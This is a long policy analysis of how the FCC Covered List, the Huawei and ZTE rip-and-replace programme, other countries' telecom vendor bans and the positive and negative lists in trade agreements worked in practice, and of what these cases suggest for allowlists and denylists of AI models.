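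The last gap was online sales, where marketplaces argued that they don't sell the goods that third parties list. In July 2026 the FCC ruled that marketplaces are responsible if they list a device and also handle, for example, its storage, billing or delivery. Subject to some exemptions, they must also display the FCC ID of certified devices. Retail groups said that platforms couldn't check compliance for millions of products. The FCC replied that the same groups had boasted of a voluntary campaign that removed three million illegal listings in six months. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) noted that a marketplace can confirm that an ID exists but can't reliably confirm at scale that it belongs to the product on sale. An approval number for AI models would have the same weakness unless it were tied to the model's weights.

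### From named companies to whole categories

Until December 2025, the Covered List identified equipment by who made or supplied it. The government then began to list whole categories of products made abroad, regardless of the manufacturer. It added drones and their critical components on December 22, 2025, consumer routers on March 23, 2026, and, on July 28, 2026, advanced robots and power inverters, which convert current between, for example, a solar battery and the grid. These listings also cover products that US companies make abroad, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out.

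For new products, these entries work as allowlists. Hively (2026), in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, found no consumer router that was wholly a US product. To escape the ban under the FCC's proposed test, a product would have to be manufactured in the United States, with domestic components making up more than 65% of the cost of its parts. Few routers are likely to meet even that standard, so most new ones need an exception.

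The exception is called a conditional approval, and a company gets one as follows:

1. It applies to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. It discloses its ownership, its supply chain, a list of the product's parts and details of its software and firmware.
2. It commits to a plan for moving manufacturing to the United States.
3. If the department approves the product, the FCC must take it off the Covered List for a limited time. The FCC (2026) explained this duty when it exempted several Nokia routers until October 31, 2027: an approval counts as an official finding that the device poses no security risk.
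4. The product then goes through ordinary FCC authorization.

The government can end the approval if the company knowingly breaks the approval's terms or gives false information on an important point. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to also start revoking the product's ordinary authorization when an approval ends this way.

Some companies got approval much faster than others. Netgear and Adtran had theirs 22 days after the router ban, and Amazon got its approval eight days later. ASUS waited almost six months, until September 2026, for an approval that lasts until March 6, 2028. TP-Link still had none at that point, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*. Approvals also vary in scope. One covers a single model from the manufacturer Vantiva, while the ASUS approval covers its entire range of consumer routers, as Telecompaper's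 *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports. Approving a whole range reduces the number of applications, but officials must then trust the company about products that may not exist yet.

The criteria illustrate a risk for any allowlist of AI models. Once officials can refuse a whole category of products, they can ask for things that have little to do with the original danger. For example, a company's plan to build factories in the United States is weak evidence that the routers it sells today are secure. In *Tip of the Spear*, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy". Castro feared that approval of AI models would give officials this kind of leverage.

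The FCC also added the category entries very quickly. It added the drone entry one day after a finding by an interagency body that the government didn't name, as Mondaq reports, and the inverter and robot entries one day after the findings on them. The law firm Steptoe says the FCC has no discretion once it receives such a finding. By contrast, the FCC took 17 months, with public comment, to turn its 2021 proposal into the 2022 ban. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that the earlier process against Huawei and ZTE was more precise and more likely to survive in court.

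The government soon narrowed some of the new entries. Sixteen days after listing drones, the FCC exempted those on the Department of War's Blue UAS Cleared List of approved drones and those that count as domestic under the 65% test, because the department had found that neither group posed an unacceptable risk. The department's allowlist thus became an exception to the FCC's ban. The exemption was due to end in January 2027, but the government later extended it by a year. In June 2026 the FCC also took toy drones off the Covered List, according to *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes*, a summary by the test laboratory BACL. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on August 20, 2026, the FCC revised the definition of a covered inverter, 23 days after listing inverters.

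When the government bars a whole category, it doesn't have to identify each dangerous product, but it immediately bars some safe ones too. The FCC's experience suggests that officials can correct the obvious mistakes within weeks or months. Correcting the less obvious ones depends on a company being willing to apply, disclose its suppliers and promise to move its factories. A ban on all foreign open-weight models, for example, would affect many small developers who couldn't do any of this.

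### Security updates for barred devices

In October 2025 the FCC prohibited changes to any equipment on the Covered List, even equipment it had approved before the listing. It wanted to stop companies from getting round the ban by altering approved products. When the government listed foreign drones two months later, the rule also barred manufacturers from issuing security updates to fix flaws in drones that Americans already owned.

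The FCC waived the rule for drone software on January 21, 2026, 30 days after it listed the drones. For routers, it issued the waiver on the day it listed them. In May it extended both waivers until January 1, 2029, and widened them to include software updates that worsen a device's reported radio characteristics. In July it proposed to permanently exempt updates that protect consumers, for all equipment it had approved before listing it.

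Hardware was the next problem, because parts go out of production and replacing a chip changes the device. Since May 2026 the FCC has granted one-year waivers for limited hardware changes to routers, after requests from AT&T, the cable industry's association and others who faced shortages. In October it granted the first such waiver for a robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received it for its factory robots.

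The same thing could easily happen with AI models. Suppose a regulator bans new versions of Tern, the invented model from the earlier example, but lets hospitals keep using the version they have. Without an exception for repairs, its developer Norfield couldn't patch Tern against the prompt that gets it to write attacks on electricity grids, and the ban would leave the public with the most dangerous version. Any list of AI models therefore needs a rule for repairs from the first day.

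That rule would be harder to write for AI models. The FCC's proposal would allow updates that maintain existing functions, fix vulnerabilities or keep a device compatible with other software. A router patch usually does one of these things and little else. Retraining a model to fix a weakness can also change what it can do, and a developer could describe almost any new version as a repair. The regulator would need a test that distinguishes repairs from changes in capability, like the radio tests for interference. An exception would also help less with open-weight models, since Norfield can't make anyone who downloaded Tern install the repaired version.

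### Hikvision v. FCC

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules in court. In *Hikvision v. FCC* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of what it reviewed but rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure". The Covered List bars the use of the companies' cameras for surveillance of such infrastructure, which the FCC had defined to include everything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, among them food and agriculture. The court found it "entirely implausible" that every system connected to farming or the water supply was critical to national security, and told the FCC to write a definition that fitted the statute.

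In July 2026, the FCC adopted a new definition of critical infrastructure that covers only systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The FCC still refers to 16 sectors as guidance, but only where a system helps to provide one of 55 "national critical functions" identified by the Department of Homeland Security. Hikvision had proposed a closed list of ten kinds of system, which the FCC rejected because it left out some systems used in communications, emergency services, health care and other sectors. Hikvision argued that the new definition would make little or no practical difference.

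Hikvision gained little from its victory in the meantime, because the FCC wouldn't approve any compliance plan without the missing definition, so the company still couldn't get new models authorized. The government also had to suspend part of the June 2026 import ban until the definition was ready. Anyone who lists AI models by use, for example by banning a model from "critical" or "high-risk" work, should expect a similar dispute, and the default rule will determine which side is worse off until it is resolved.

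A second case, which Hikvision filed in December 2025, is about the October 2025 rules, including the procedure for banning older models. The case was still pending when the FCC used that procedure in June 2026.

### Costs, benefits and missing evidence

The FCC estimated that its July 2026 order would cost at most $300 million once and less than $40 million a year after that. Both figures come from the rule on showing FCC IDs online:

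- For the one-time cost, the FCC assumed that 1,500 marketplaces would each spend $191,333 on programming, testing, legal review and training. This comes to $287 million. The number of marketplaces is deliberately high, at a hundred times the 15 largest platforms.
- For the yearly cost, it assumed that 426,420 sellers would each update ten listings and spend ten minutes on each, at $51.58 an hour. This comes to about $37 million.

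The FCC's cost estimate covers only the part of the order that was easy to count. It excludes the component ban, where the FCC expected most of the cost to come from redesigning products and replacing parts. The FCC thought few companies would have to do this, but it couldn't tell which. The estimate also excludes the category bans, which came from separate decisions. On its blog, Project DisCo, CCIA puts the cost of restrictions based on where products are made at about $4.4 billion over five years. CCIA represents technology companies that oppose such restrictions, so its figure may be high.

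The benefits are far less certain. The FCC said they could exceed $1 billion a year, but its summary table gives no quantitative estimate. Its reasoning starts from a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. Preventing 1% of this would save roughly $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year, but the FCC gave no evidence that the order would prevent 1%, or any other share. If the one-time cost is spread over five years, the order costs about $100 million a year. It would pay for itself by preventing 0.1% to 0.2% of the damage, though nobody has shown that it would prevent even that much.

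Enforcement cases are similarly limited as evidence, because they show which methods of evasion companies try but not how many succeed without being caught. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reports that in July 2026 the FCC proposed fines against eight companies that had allegedly ignored its letters about restricted devices. That month the FCC also accused Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming that its foreign drones were American. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had named a US assembler, which the rules didn't require, and the assembler denied having built the drones. A company that hadn't named an assembler might still be selling such drones.

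The cases also don't show whether American networks are safer. According to FDD (2026), thousands of authorized devices with components from listed companies are still installed across the country. In its July 2026 analysis, the FCC didn't compare attacks before and after the 2022 ban, or attacks on networks with and without the listed equipment. To find out whether its list worked, an AI regulator would have to start counting incidents before the list took effect.

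## What it cost to remove Huawei and ZTE from networks

The FCC's ban on new authorizations did not apply to the Huawei and ZTE equipment already in US networks. Some small carriers had built most of their networks with it. Removing it required a separate programme, known as Rip and Replace, and the work was unfinished more than six years after the FCC designated the two companies as threats.

### How the dependence built up

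In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned companies not to buy from Huawei or ZTE. The warning had no legal force, and rural carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap. After the FCC formally designated the two companies in 2020, carriers couldn't use its $8.3 billion-a-year subsidy fund to buy or even maintain their equipment, but they didn't have to remove it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). The FCC then adopted a rule requiring subsidised carriers to remove the equipment, and a programme to reimburse the smaller ones once Congress provided at least $1.6 billion.

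That figure came from a survey the FCC ordered in 2019, in which subsidised carriers had to report whether they had Huawei or ZTE equipment and what replacing it would cost. According to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), 52 carriers put the total cost at $1.837 billion, of which at least $1.62 billion would qualify for reimbursement.

By July 2022 the FCC had accepted cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, 2.7 times the survey's total. One likely reason is that the survey missed companies, since Law Street Media's *FCC Analyzes Cost of Removing Huawei and ZTE from US Networks* notes that some eligible companies may not have taken part. Little of the increase came from Congress raising the size limit for applicants from 2 million customers to 10 million, because applicants within the old limit accounted for $4.64 billion of the total,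 based on figures in Converge Digest (2022).

### How the reimbursement programme works

The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) sets out the later stages. From start to finish, a carrier goes through these steps:

1. It applies with an estimate of the cost of removing, replacing and disposing of all the Huawei and ZTE equipment in its network. Carriers with 2 million customers or fewer have first call on the money.
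2. The FCC compares the estimate with a catalogue of normal prices and sets the most it will pay.
3. The carrier has one year from its first payment to do the work. It sends in its invoices and reports on progress every 90 days.
4. Within 10 days of the deadline it certifies the result. It then has 120 days to send any remaining invoices and another 60 to account for all the money.
5. Inspectors check that the carrier has spent the money properly and destroyed the equipment.

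The FCC initially found 122 of 181 applications materially deficient, typically because they lacked a proper cost estimate or supporting documents, according to Mintz's *What's New in 5G* (2022). Those applicants had 15 days to correct their applications.

Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds* reports that the FCC therefore offered the first group of applicants about 39.5 cents on the dollar, though they still had to remove all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC (2026) announced that it repaid the loan in September 2026, after a June spectrum auction brought in $3.572 billion. Taxpayers still bore the cost, because auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

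| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.84 billion | Survey estimate from 52 carriers |
| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money Congress appropriated |
| February 2022 | $5.6 billion | Total that applicants sought |
| July 2022 | $4.98 billion | Estimates the FCC found reasonable |
| March 2025 | $3.08 billion | Treasury loan |
| May 2026 | $1.49 billion | Claims the FCC had approved for payment |

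The $4.98 billion is an estimate, and the final total could be lower. In the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), approved claims came to 30% of that amount, but they will rise because unfinished projects were still incurring costs. The estimate also excludes the work of running the programme. By May 2026, the FCC and its contractor, Ernst & Young, had received 57,743 claims, more than 450 for each project in the main group.

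### How much of the work is done

By June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects in the main group as finished. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares this with 13 in December 2025, which suggests the number quadrupled in six months.

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) explains in a footnote why its count of 13 certified carriers is lower than the count six months earlier. Carriers that had certified before the 2025 money arrived could use it for further work, and then had to certify again. The FCC left them out of the count until they did, unless they had already completed the whole closing procedure. So some of the 40 new certifications may come from carriers that had finished once before. The FCC's estimates of completed work are easier to compare,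 and they rose from 21% of projects in December 2025 to 42% in June 2026. In mid-2023, before the extra money, the estimate was 13% of recipients, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Estimates 13 Percent of Rip & Replace Recipients Are Done*.

Even the better figure is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because a project counts as unfinished until the new network is complete, whether or not the old equipment is gone. For example, Advantage Cellular had removed all its Huawei and ZTE equipment by May 2026 but was waiting for the last three pieces of the replacement. Viaero Wireless, which holds 22 of the 126 projects, still had Huawei equipment on its towers and promised to remove it by the end of the year.

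### Why it took so long

Lack of money was the main cause of delay at first. In October 2023 the FCC granted several six-month extensions for this reason, Fierce Network reported. Full funding in 2025 solved the problem and started a new one-year period, with a deadline of May 8, 2026 for most carriers.

Carriers also reported trouble getting replacement equipment in 35% of the updates behind the June 2026 report, twice the share six months earlier. They mentioned a shortage of workers in another 15%, the weather in 15% and permits in 11%. A week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies more time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) describes one company that had to move a migratory bird's nest and another, in Alaska, that had to bring in materials by barge and helicopter.

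The details in the FCC's extension order are more relevant to AI, because several of the delays had nothing to do with towers. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, couldn't run its old and new networks at the same time, so it had to wait for software that was late and then switch the whole country at once. Pine Telephone began installing a new router and found it was incompatible with the rest of its network. Viaero waited for power equipment that AI data centres were also buying.

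The FCC said in May that it expected to grant no further extensions, but it granted four in June and four more in September. By then most carriers in the main group had until November 8, 2026, and one, NfinityLink, had until March 2027, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). NfinityLink had received the wrong core equipment and then defective power supplies, and was then hit by a ransomware attack. Level 3, a larger carrier that got only 29.79% of its approved costs, has until May 2027. The FCC's next progress report is due in December 2026.

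Strict deadlines would have had drawbacks too. In February 2026 the carriers' trade association warned that rural areas might lose service if the FCC enforced the May deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline*, 2026). The association stood to benefit from a delay, but the risk was real, because a carrier that removes a radio before its replacement arrives has no signal to offer.

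Checking that the old equipment is gone has also been difficult. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors in. A provider in Utah later paid $11,000 after admitting it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment, as Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports.

The FCC's progress reports cover projects, claims and dollars, but not how many attacks the removal prevented. Removal may not have closed the most important route into telecom networks. In 2025, US and allied agencies reported that hackers backed by the Chinese government had broken into networks around the world through known flaws in routers and firewalls, including some made by Cisco, an American company. Removing Huawei equipment could still have prevented other attacks.

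### Britain and the EU

Britain named Huawei even though it had tested the company's equipment for a decade. Since 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and overseen by British officials had examined the company's products and source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks because Huawei's engineering was poor. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Because Huawei's future products would need different parts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of assessing them.

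That July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A 2021 law gave ministers the power to enforce this, and in October 2022 they sent a "designated vendor direction" to 35 operators. The direction also set earlier deadlines for the most sensitive parts of the network. Ministers moved the deadline for the core, the central systems that route traffic, from January to December 2023 after operators warned of outages. BT, the largest operator, still missed the new deadline for some older services.

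The British government paid the operators nothing. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT put its own share at £500 million. Operators had seven and a half years between the announcement and the final deadline, which lowered the cost because they could replace much of the equipment when they would have upgraded it anyway. But the long deadline also means that the equipment stays in use for most of those years.

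The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that member states assess suppliers and restrict risky ones, but left the decisions to them. By June 2023, according to the European Commission, 24 of the 27 had passed or were preparing laws that gave them the powers to do this, but only 10 had used such powers to restrict or exclude a supplier. Sweden had ordered the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from its 5G networks by 2025. Germany, which relied heavily on Huawei, waited until 2024, when its operators agreed to remove the two companies' equipment from their core 5G networks by the end of 2026. On the masts, the operators only have to replace the management software, by the end of 2029.

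In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules that would give mobile operators 36 months to remove a high-risk supplier's key components once the EU had listed that supplier. This would stop a supplier excluded from one EU country from continuing to supply another, but the countries that had delayed removing the equipment would face the highest costs.

Estimates of Europe's costs differ enormously, and the people who paid for them had interests in the answer:

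- The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2019 that banning Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe and delay it by 18 months. Huawei is a member.
- Oxford Economics estimated the same year that excluding a major supplier would raise a country's 5G investment costs by 8% to 29%. Huawei commissioned the study.
- Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that sells its research to operators and has long warned about Chinese equipment, put the cost of replacing it in Europe at about $3.5 billion.

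The GSMA's estimate included the higher prices that operators would pay with fewer suppliers competing, whereas Strand Consult's counted mainly equipment that operators would have to replace early. Estimates of the cost of banning an AI model could differ in the same way, because they could include only the cost of switching to another model or also the higher prices that the remaining providers could charge.

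### India's allowlist

Since June 2021, Indian operators have been allowed to add only "trusted products" from "trusted sources" to their networks. An operator submits the product it wants to buy, and the supplier discloses where the parts come from. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a senior government official, then decides whether to approve it. The rules also allow a list of banned suppliers, but India can exclude Huawei without naming it there, by not approving the company.

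Indian operators can keep and maintain their existing equipment, so India avoided a removal bill like the American one. But its dependence on the old suppliers declines only as fast as that equipment wears out. An allowlist that starts after a product is in wide use therefore has the same problem as a late denylist. The government has to pay for removal, make the users pay, or accept the risk for years.

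India's approach stops the problem from growing and gives officials a record of what operators add. The FCC had no such record for Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2019, so it had to ask operators what they had.

### The ZTE order of 2018

A listing can also end for reasons unrelated to the danger. In 2017 ZTE admitted that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department suspended a denial order, a seven-year ban on supplying the company. In April 2018 the department activated the ban because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved.

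The order barred anyone from selling ZTE the American chips and software it depended on, but did not restrict ZTE's own sales. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations.

President Trump then wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, because too many Chinese jobs were at stake. He linked the case to the trade deal the two countries were negotiating. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the order on July 13, less than three months after activating it. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law and instead restricted what federal agencies could buy from ZTE and Huawei.

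The settlement did secure a large fine from ZTE and monitors who could detect new violations, but its timing and the president's own explanation make it hard to believe that compliance was the only consideration. Once companies and foreign governments think a listing is negotiable, they have a reason to bargain instead of fixing the problem. They can bargain over approvals in the same way. A statute could make such bargaining harder under either list by requiring officials to publish evidence that the original danger has gone before they reverse a decision.

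### What carries over to AI models

A provider can switch off a hosted AI model within hours, and many customers could send their requests to another model soon afterwards, without waiting for steel, tower crews or dry weather. But an immediate ban would still leave customers without a service, as removing radios early would have left rural phone users. A hospital whose software depends on Tern, the invented model from the earlier example, would have to adapt that software to another model and retest it, and might find, as Pine Telephone did with its router, that the replacement didn't fit. A regulator that bans a hosted model therefore has to choose between an outage and a grace period, though the grace period could last weeks or months instead of years.

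Open-weight models are harder to remove than telecom equipment. An inspector can visit a mast and see that the radio is gone. If a company says it has deleted Tern's weights, an inspector can check the computers the company shows them, but can't confirm that nobody kept a copy. Paying for removal would help law-abiding users switch, but would do nothing about people who want the banned model for attacks.

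Dependence on AI models can also build up without the government noticing. The FCC knew which carriers received its subsidies, but its survey put the cost of removal at less than half of the eventual estimate. Nobody has a comparable list of the organisations that run a particular open-weight model, and a company may buy software without knowing which model it uses. A government that wants the option of banning models later could require its own agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure to record which models they use. These records would have helped when US agencies removed the Chinese model DeepSeek, and keeping them would cost far less than approving every model.

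The formula for comparing the two lists should include the cost of replacing a banned model. Suppose that removing a dangerous model costs users $5 billion, about the size of the US programme's approved estimates. On the earlier invented figures, a denylist would be better only if the regulator could get a dangerous model out of use within about 3.2 months, instead of 3.75. The change is small because those figures assume that only 1% of models are dangerous. The length of the removal matters much more. If it took six years, as it has for Huawei and ZTE, prior review would prevent about $5 billion of harm per model released, while review and delay would cost $262 million. Few hosted models would take nearly that long to replace, so the slow removal of telecom equipment supports prior review mainly for downloadable models and those built into equipment that owners seldom update.

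## Positive and negative lists in services trade agreements

Officials will soon have to apply any list of AI models to models built after they wrote it. Trade negotiators have faced this problem since the 1990s, because the lists in their treaties stay in force for decades while companies invent new services. Their treaties show how each kind of list applies to a new service, and two lawsuits show how judges decide whether an old entry covers it.

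### How the two lists work

Governments negotiate and enforce global trade rules through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995), each member has a positive list, called a schedule, of the service sectors it promises to open to foreign companies. Roy and Sauvé explain in *Preferential Frontiers in Services Trade Governance* that a government keeps full discretion to introduce new restrictions in any sector not on its list.

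Members choose which subsectors to open from a standard list of about 155. *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2013) reports that the United States had opened 110 and Moldova 147. Within each opened subsector the method reverses, and everything is open except for the limits the government lists.

A negative list opens every sector except those a government reserves. Negative lists are used in the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has since joined. Each government usually has two lists of exceptions. Annex I lists existing laws that the government wants to keep even though they break the agreement's rules. Annex II lists areas in which it may also pass new restrictions.

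Roy and Sauvé report that negative-list agreements now outnumber positive-list ones, although developing countries often still choose positive lists in agreements with each other. Recent agreements between large economies tend to mix the two approaches.

### One entry of each kind

The US schedule of 1994 has an entry called "Other recreational services (except sporting)". The column on market access has four lines, one for each way of supplying a service:

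| How the company supplies the service | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| From abroad, for example online | None | No limits |
| To customers who travel abroad | None | No limits |
| Through a business in the United States | The number of concessions in federal, state and local facilities is limited | Open, but governments can cap these concessions |
| Through foreign staff who come to the United States | Unbound, except as indicated in the horizontal section | No promise beyond those the United States makes for all sectors |

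"None" is therefore the most generous entry and "unbound" the least. A second column covers national treatment, the duty to treat foreign companies no worse than domestic ones.

Canada's list in its trade agreement with the EU, the *Schedule of Canada*, has a reservation for a similar business:

- Sector: recreational, cultural and sporting services.
- Sub-sector: gambling and betting.
- Industry classification: CPC 96492, the code for gambling in a United Nations classification of products.
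- Type of reservation: market access and most-favoured-nation treatment, which is the duty to treat all foreign countries alike. These are the promises that don't apply.
- Description: the province of Alberta reserves the right to "adopt or maintain" measures in this area. "Maintain" protects its present laws, and "adopt" protects laws it hasn't written yet.

The USMCA's Annex II entries follow much the same pattern. According to the International Trade Administration's *Explanatory Note Annex II* (2023), the description prevails if the lines of an entry conflict. Another line lists existing laws for information only, so omitting a law doesn't weaken the reservation.

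Alberta's entry is narrow and gives an exact code, but others are much wider. In the same agreement, the European Union reserves powers over public utilities and says that listing them all by sector is "not practical", partly because local authorities run so many of them. It then exempts telecoms and computer services, so they stay open.

### What old words cover

Alberta had good reason to give the code, because the United States lost a case over its entry for recreational services, which has no code.

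Antigua and Barbuda, whose companies offered online gambling to Americans, complained to the WTO about three US federal laws that prohibited it. The United States replied that it had never opened gambling to foreigners, because its entry excluded "sporting" services and that word can include gambling. The panel that first heard the case checked 13 dictionary definitions and disagreed. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body called this method too mechanical, since some of the dictionaries defined the word to include gambling.

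The Appellate Body looked instead at how negotiators had drawn up their schedules. The WTO's standard list of sectors referred to the UN classification, which puts gambling under "other recreational services" and not under "sporting services". The United States had left out the UN codes but closely copied the list's wording, and earlier drafts of its schedule said that its commitments matched the list unless otherwise specified. The Appellate Body therefore concluded that the United States had included gambling in its commitments.

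The remaining question was whether a ban broke the United States' promise not to limit the number of foreign suppliers. The United States argued that it did not, because its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body disagreed and treated a complete ban as a limit of zero. Irwin and Weiler (2008) agree with the result but accuse the judges of "a textual fetish and a policy phobia". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the GATS, took the case as proof that governments that fully open a sector lose the power to ban things in it.

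That is an overstatement, because the GATS has an exception for laws that protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws served this purpose. The United States lost because it hadn't shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw gambling from its schedule, which required it to negotiate compensation with other members.

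The second case was about a newer technology, online music distribution. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it listed "sound recording distribution services" among the sectors it was opening. It later barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music online. China argued that the entry covered only physical products such as CDs. The United States read it as covering recorded sound in any form, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009).

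In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the WTO's Appellate Body sided with the United States. China had a separate entry for distributing goods, which would already have covered CDs. It had also expressly excluded films from part of its commitment, which showed that it could write an exception when it wanted one. The Appellate Body added that the words were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Otherwise, two countries that joined in different years could write the same entry and have different obligations. Giving the service a new name, such as "network music", did not change China's commitment.

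The Appellate Body didn't need the remark about changing meanings to reach its result, because people already distributed music online in 2001 and it thought the words would have covered that even then. Neither case shows how judges would treat a service that nobody could have imagined when the government wrote the entry.

If judges let the meaning of general words expand with technology, an AI allowlist becomes more permissive over time and a denylist becomes stricter. If a regulator approved "Tern and its updates", where Tern is the invented model from the earlier example, the approval would cover whatever its developer, Norfield, later called an update. A ban on "models that write malicious software" would extend to kinds of model that don't exist yet. A cautious regulator should therefore approve exact versions but can use broader words for bans, though this leaves developers with some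 uncertainty.

Trade negotiators also had a classification that puts every product in exactly one category, with 1,811 subclasses at its most detailed level. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit in one category. The same copy of Tern can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so any list that sorts models by purpose would need a rule for models that belong to several categories.

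### Services that nobody had invented

A negative list automatically covers new services. A government that signed a negative-list agreement in 2010 without a relevant reservation committed to keeping its market open to its partners' chatbots, years before anything like today's chatbots was on sale. Under a positive list, it would have made no such commitment unless a panel decided that an old entry covered chatbots.

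Sometimes negotiators leave out a service because they think it is impossible to supply. In a sample schedule that Roy used to train officials, the entry for supplying hotels and restaurants from abroad is "unbound" because doing so isn't technically feasible. If somebody found a way to do it, the government would still be free to prohibit it.

Governments can override the default of either kind of list. Adlung and Mamdouh note that some 30 WTO members agreed to let foreign banks and insurers established in their countries offer any new financial service, so their positive lists covered these services automatically. The United States did the opposite in its negative-list agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore. It reserved the right, in all sectors, to adopt any market access restriction that the GATS allowed. These agreements therefore guaranteed market access for a new service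 only if the United States had already covered it in its positive list under the GATS.

A legislature could make similar exceptions for AI models. An allowlist could include automatic approval for small models of a familiar kind, and a denylist could include an approval requirement for any model with an ability that no earlier model had. The second rule would be harder to apply, because someone would have to test a model for new abilities before knowing whether it needed approval.

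### Ratchets and reservations for future measures

If a country limits foreign ownership of its airlines to 30% and lists this law in Annex I, a standstill clause stops it from lowering the limit below 30%. If the country later raises the limit to 49%, it can return to 30% under a standstill clause alone, but not under a ratchet clause, which makes each relaxation the new minimum.

Standstill and ratchet clauses both need a fixed starting point. In a trade agreement with Taiwan published by the New Zealand Commerce and Industry Office (2013), a listed law means the law as it stands on the day the agreement takes effect. Ratchets are typical of negative-list agreements. No GATS schedule contained one when Adlung and Mamdouh wrote, but they point out that a positive list could. Korea's GATS schedule already has a standstill clause for financial services, fixed at August 31, 1997.

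For AI models, a ratchet would mean that once the regulator had approved Tern or dropped a condition on its use, it couldn't reverse the decision. Norfield and its customers could then invest without fearing a change of policy. But when a researcher found the prompt that gets Tern to write attacks on electricity grids, the regulator would have no remedy. A ratchet makes sense for requirements unrelated to safety, such as where a company locates its servers. Applying one to safety decisions would be a serious mistake for hosted models, and a less serious one for models with open weights.

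A ratchet could also work in the other direction, allowing the regulator to add bans but never lift them. A denylist with no procedure for removing entries would have this effect.

A reservation for future measures is more useful. A legislature could adopt a denylist for most models but reserve the regulator's right to require prior approval later for certain categories, such as models that can design pathogens. Developers would know in advance where stricter rules might come, and officials wouldn't have to wait for a new law. But a vague reservation deters investment without making anyone safer. One entry in New Zealand's trade agreement with Britain applies to "all sectors" but only for certain subjects, starting with public law enforcement (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Annex II Cross-Border Trade in Services and Investment Non-Conforming Measures*). A reservation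 over all AI models "that may pose a risk" would have no such limit, and would leave developers about as uncertain as if the legislature had promised nothing.

### Whether the method matters

Supporters of negative lists, such as the economists Hufbauer, Jensen and Stephenson, blame the positive list for the limited liberalisation under the GATS. They argue that under a negative list, governments have to justify each exception and everyone can see where the barriers are. Adlung and Mamdouh, who worked in the WTO's services division, disagree. They call the lists a form of bookkeeping and present an invented schedule in both formats to show that either can record the same commitments. In their view, how far a government opens its services markets depends on political will.

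Their own data seem at first to contradict them. They compared 40 regional agreements with the same countries' GATS schedules, checking market access and national treatment in each of the 155 subsectors for each of the four ways of supplying a service. These are the average shares of possible commitments that changed:

| Change from the GATS | 19 positive-list agreements | 21 negative-list agreements |
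|---|---|---|
| Better market access | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| Better national treatment | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Worse market access | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Worse national treatment | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Adlung and Mamdouh reply that the two groups of agreements involved different countries. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, which all had negative-list agreements, had opened only 17 to 29 subsectors under the GATS, so they had far more room to improve. At least one of the United States, Mexico and Chile also took part in 20 of the 21 negative-list agreements, but in only five of the 19 positive-list ones. The difference in averages may therefore reflect these three countries' trade policies more than the type of list.

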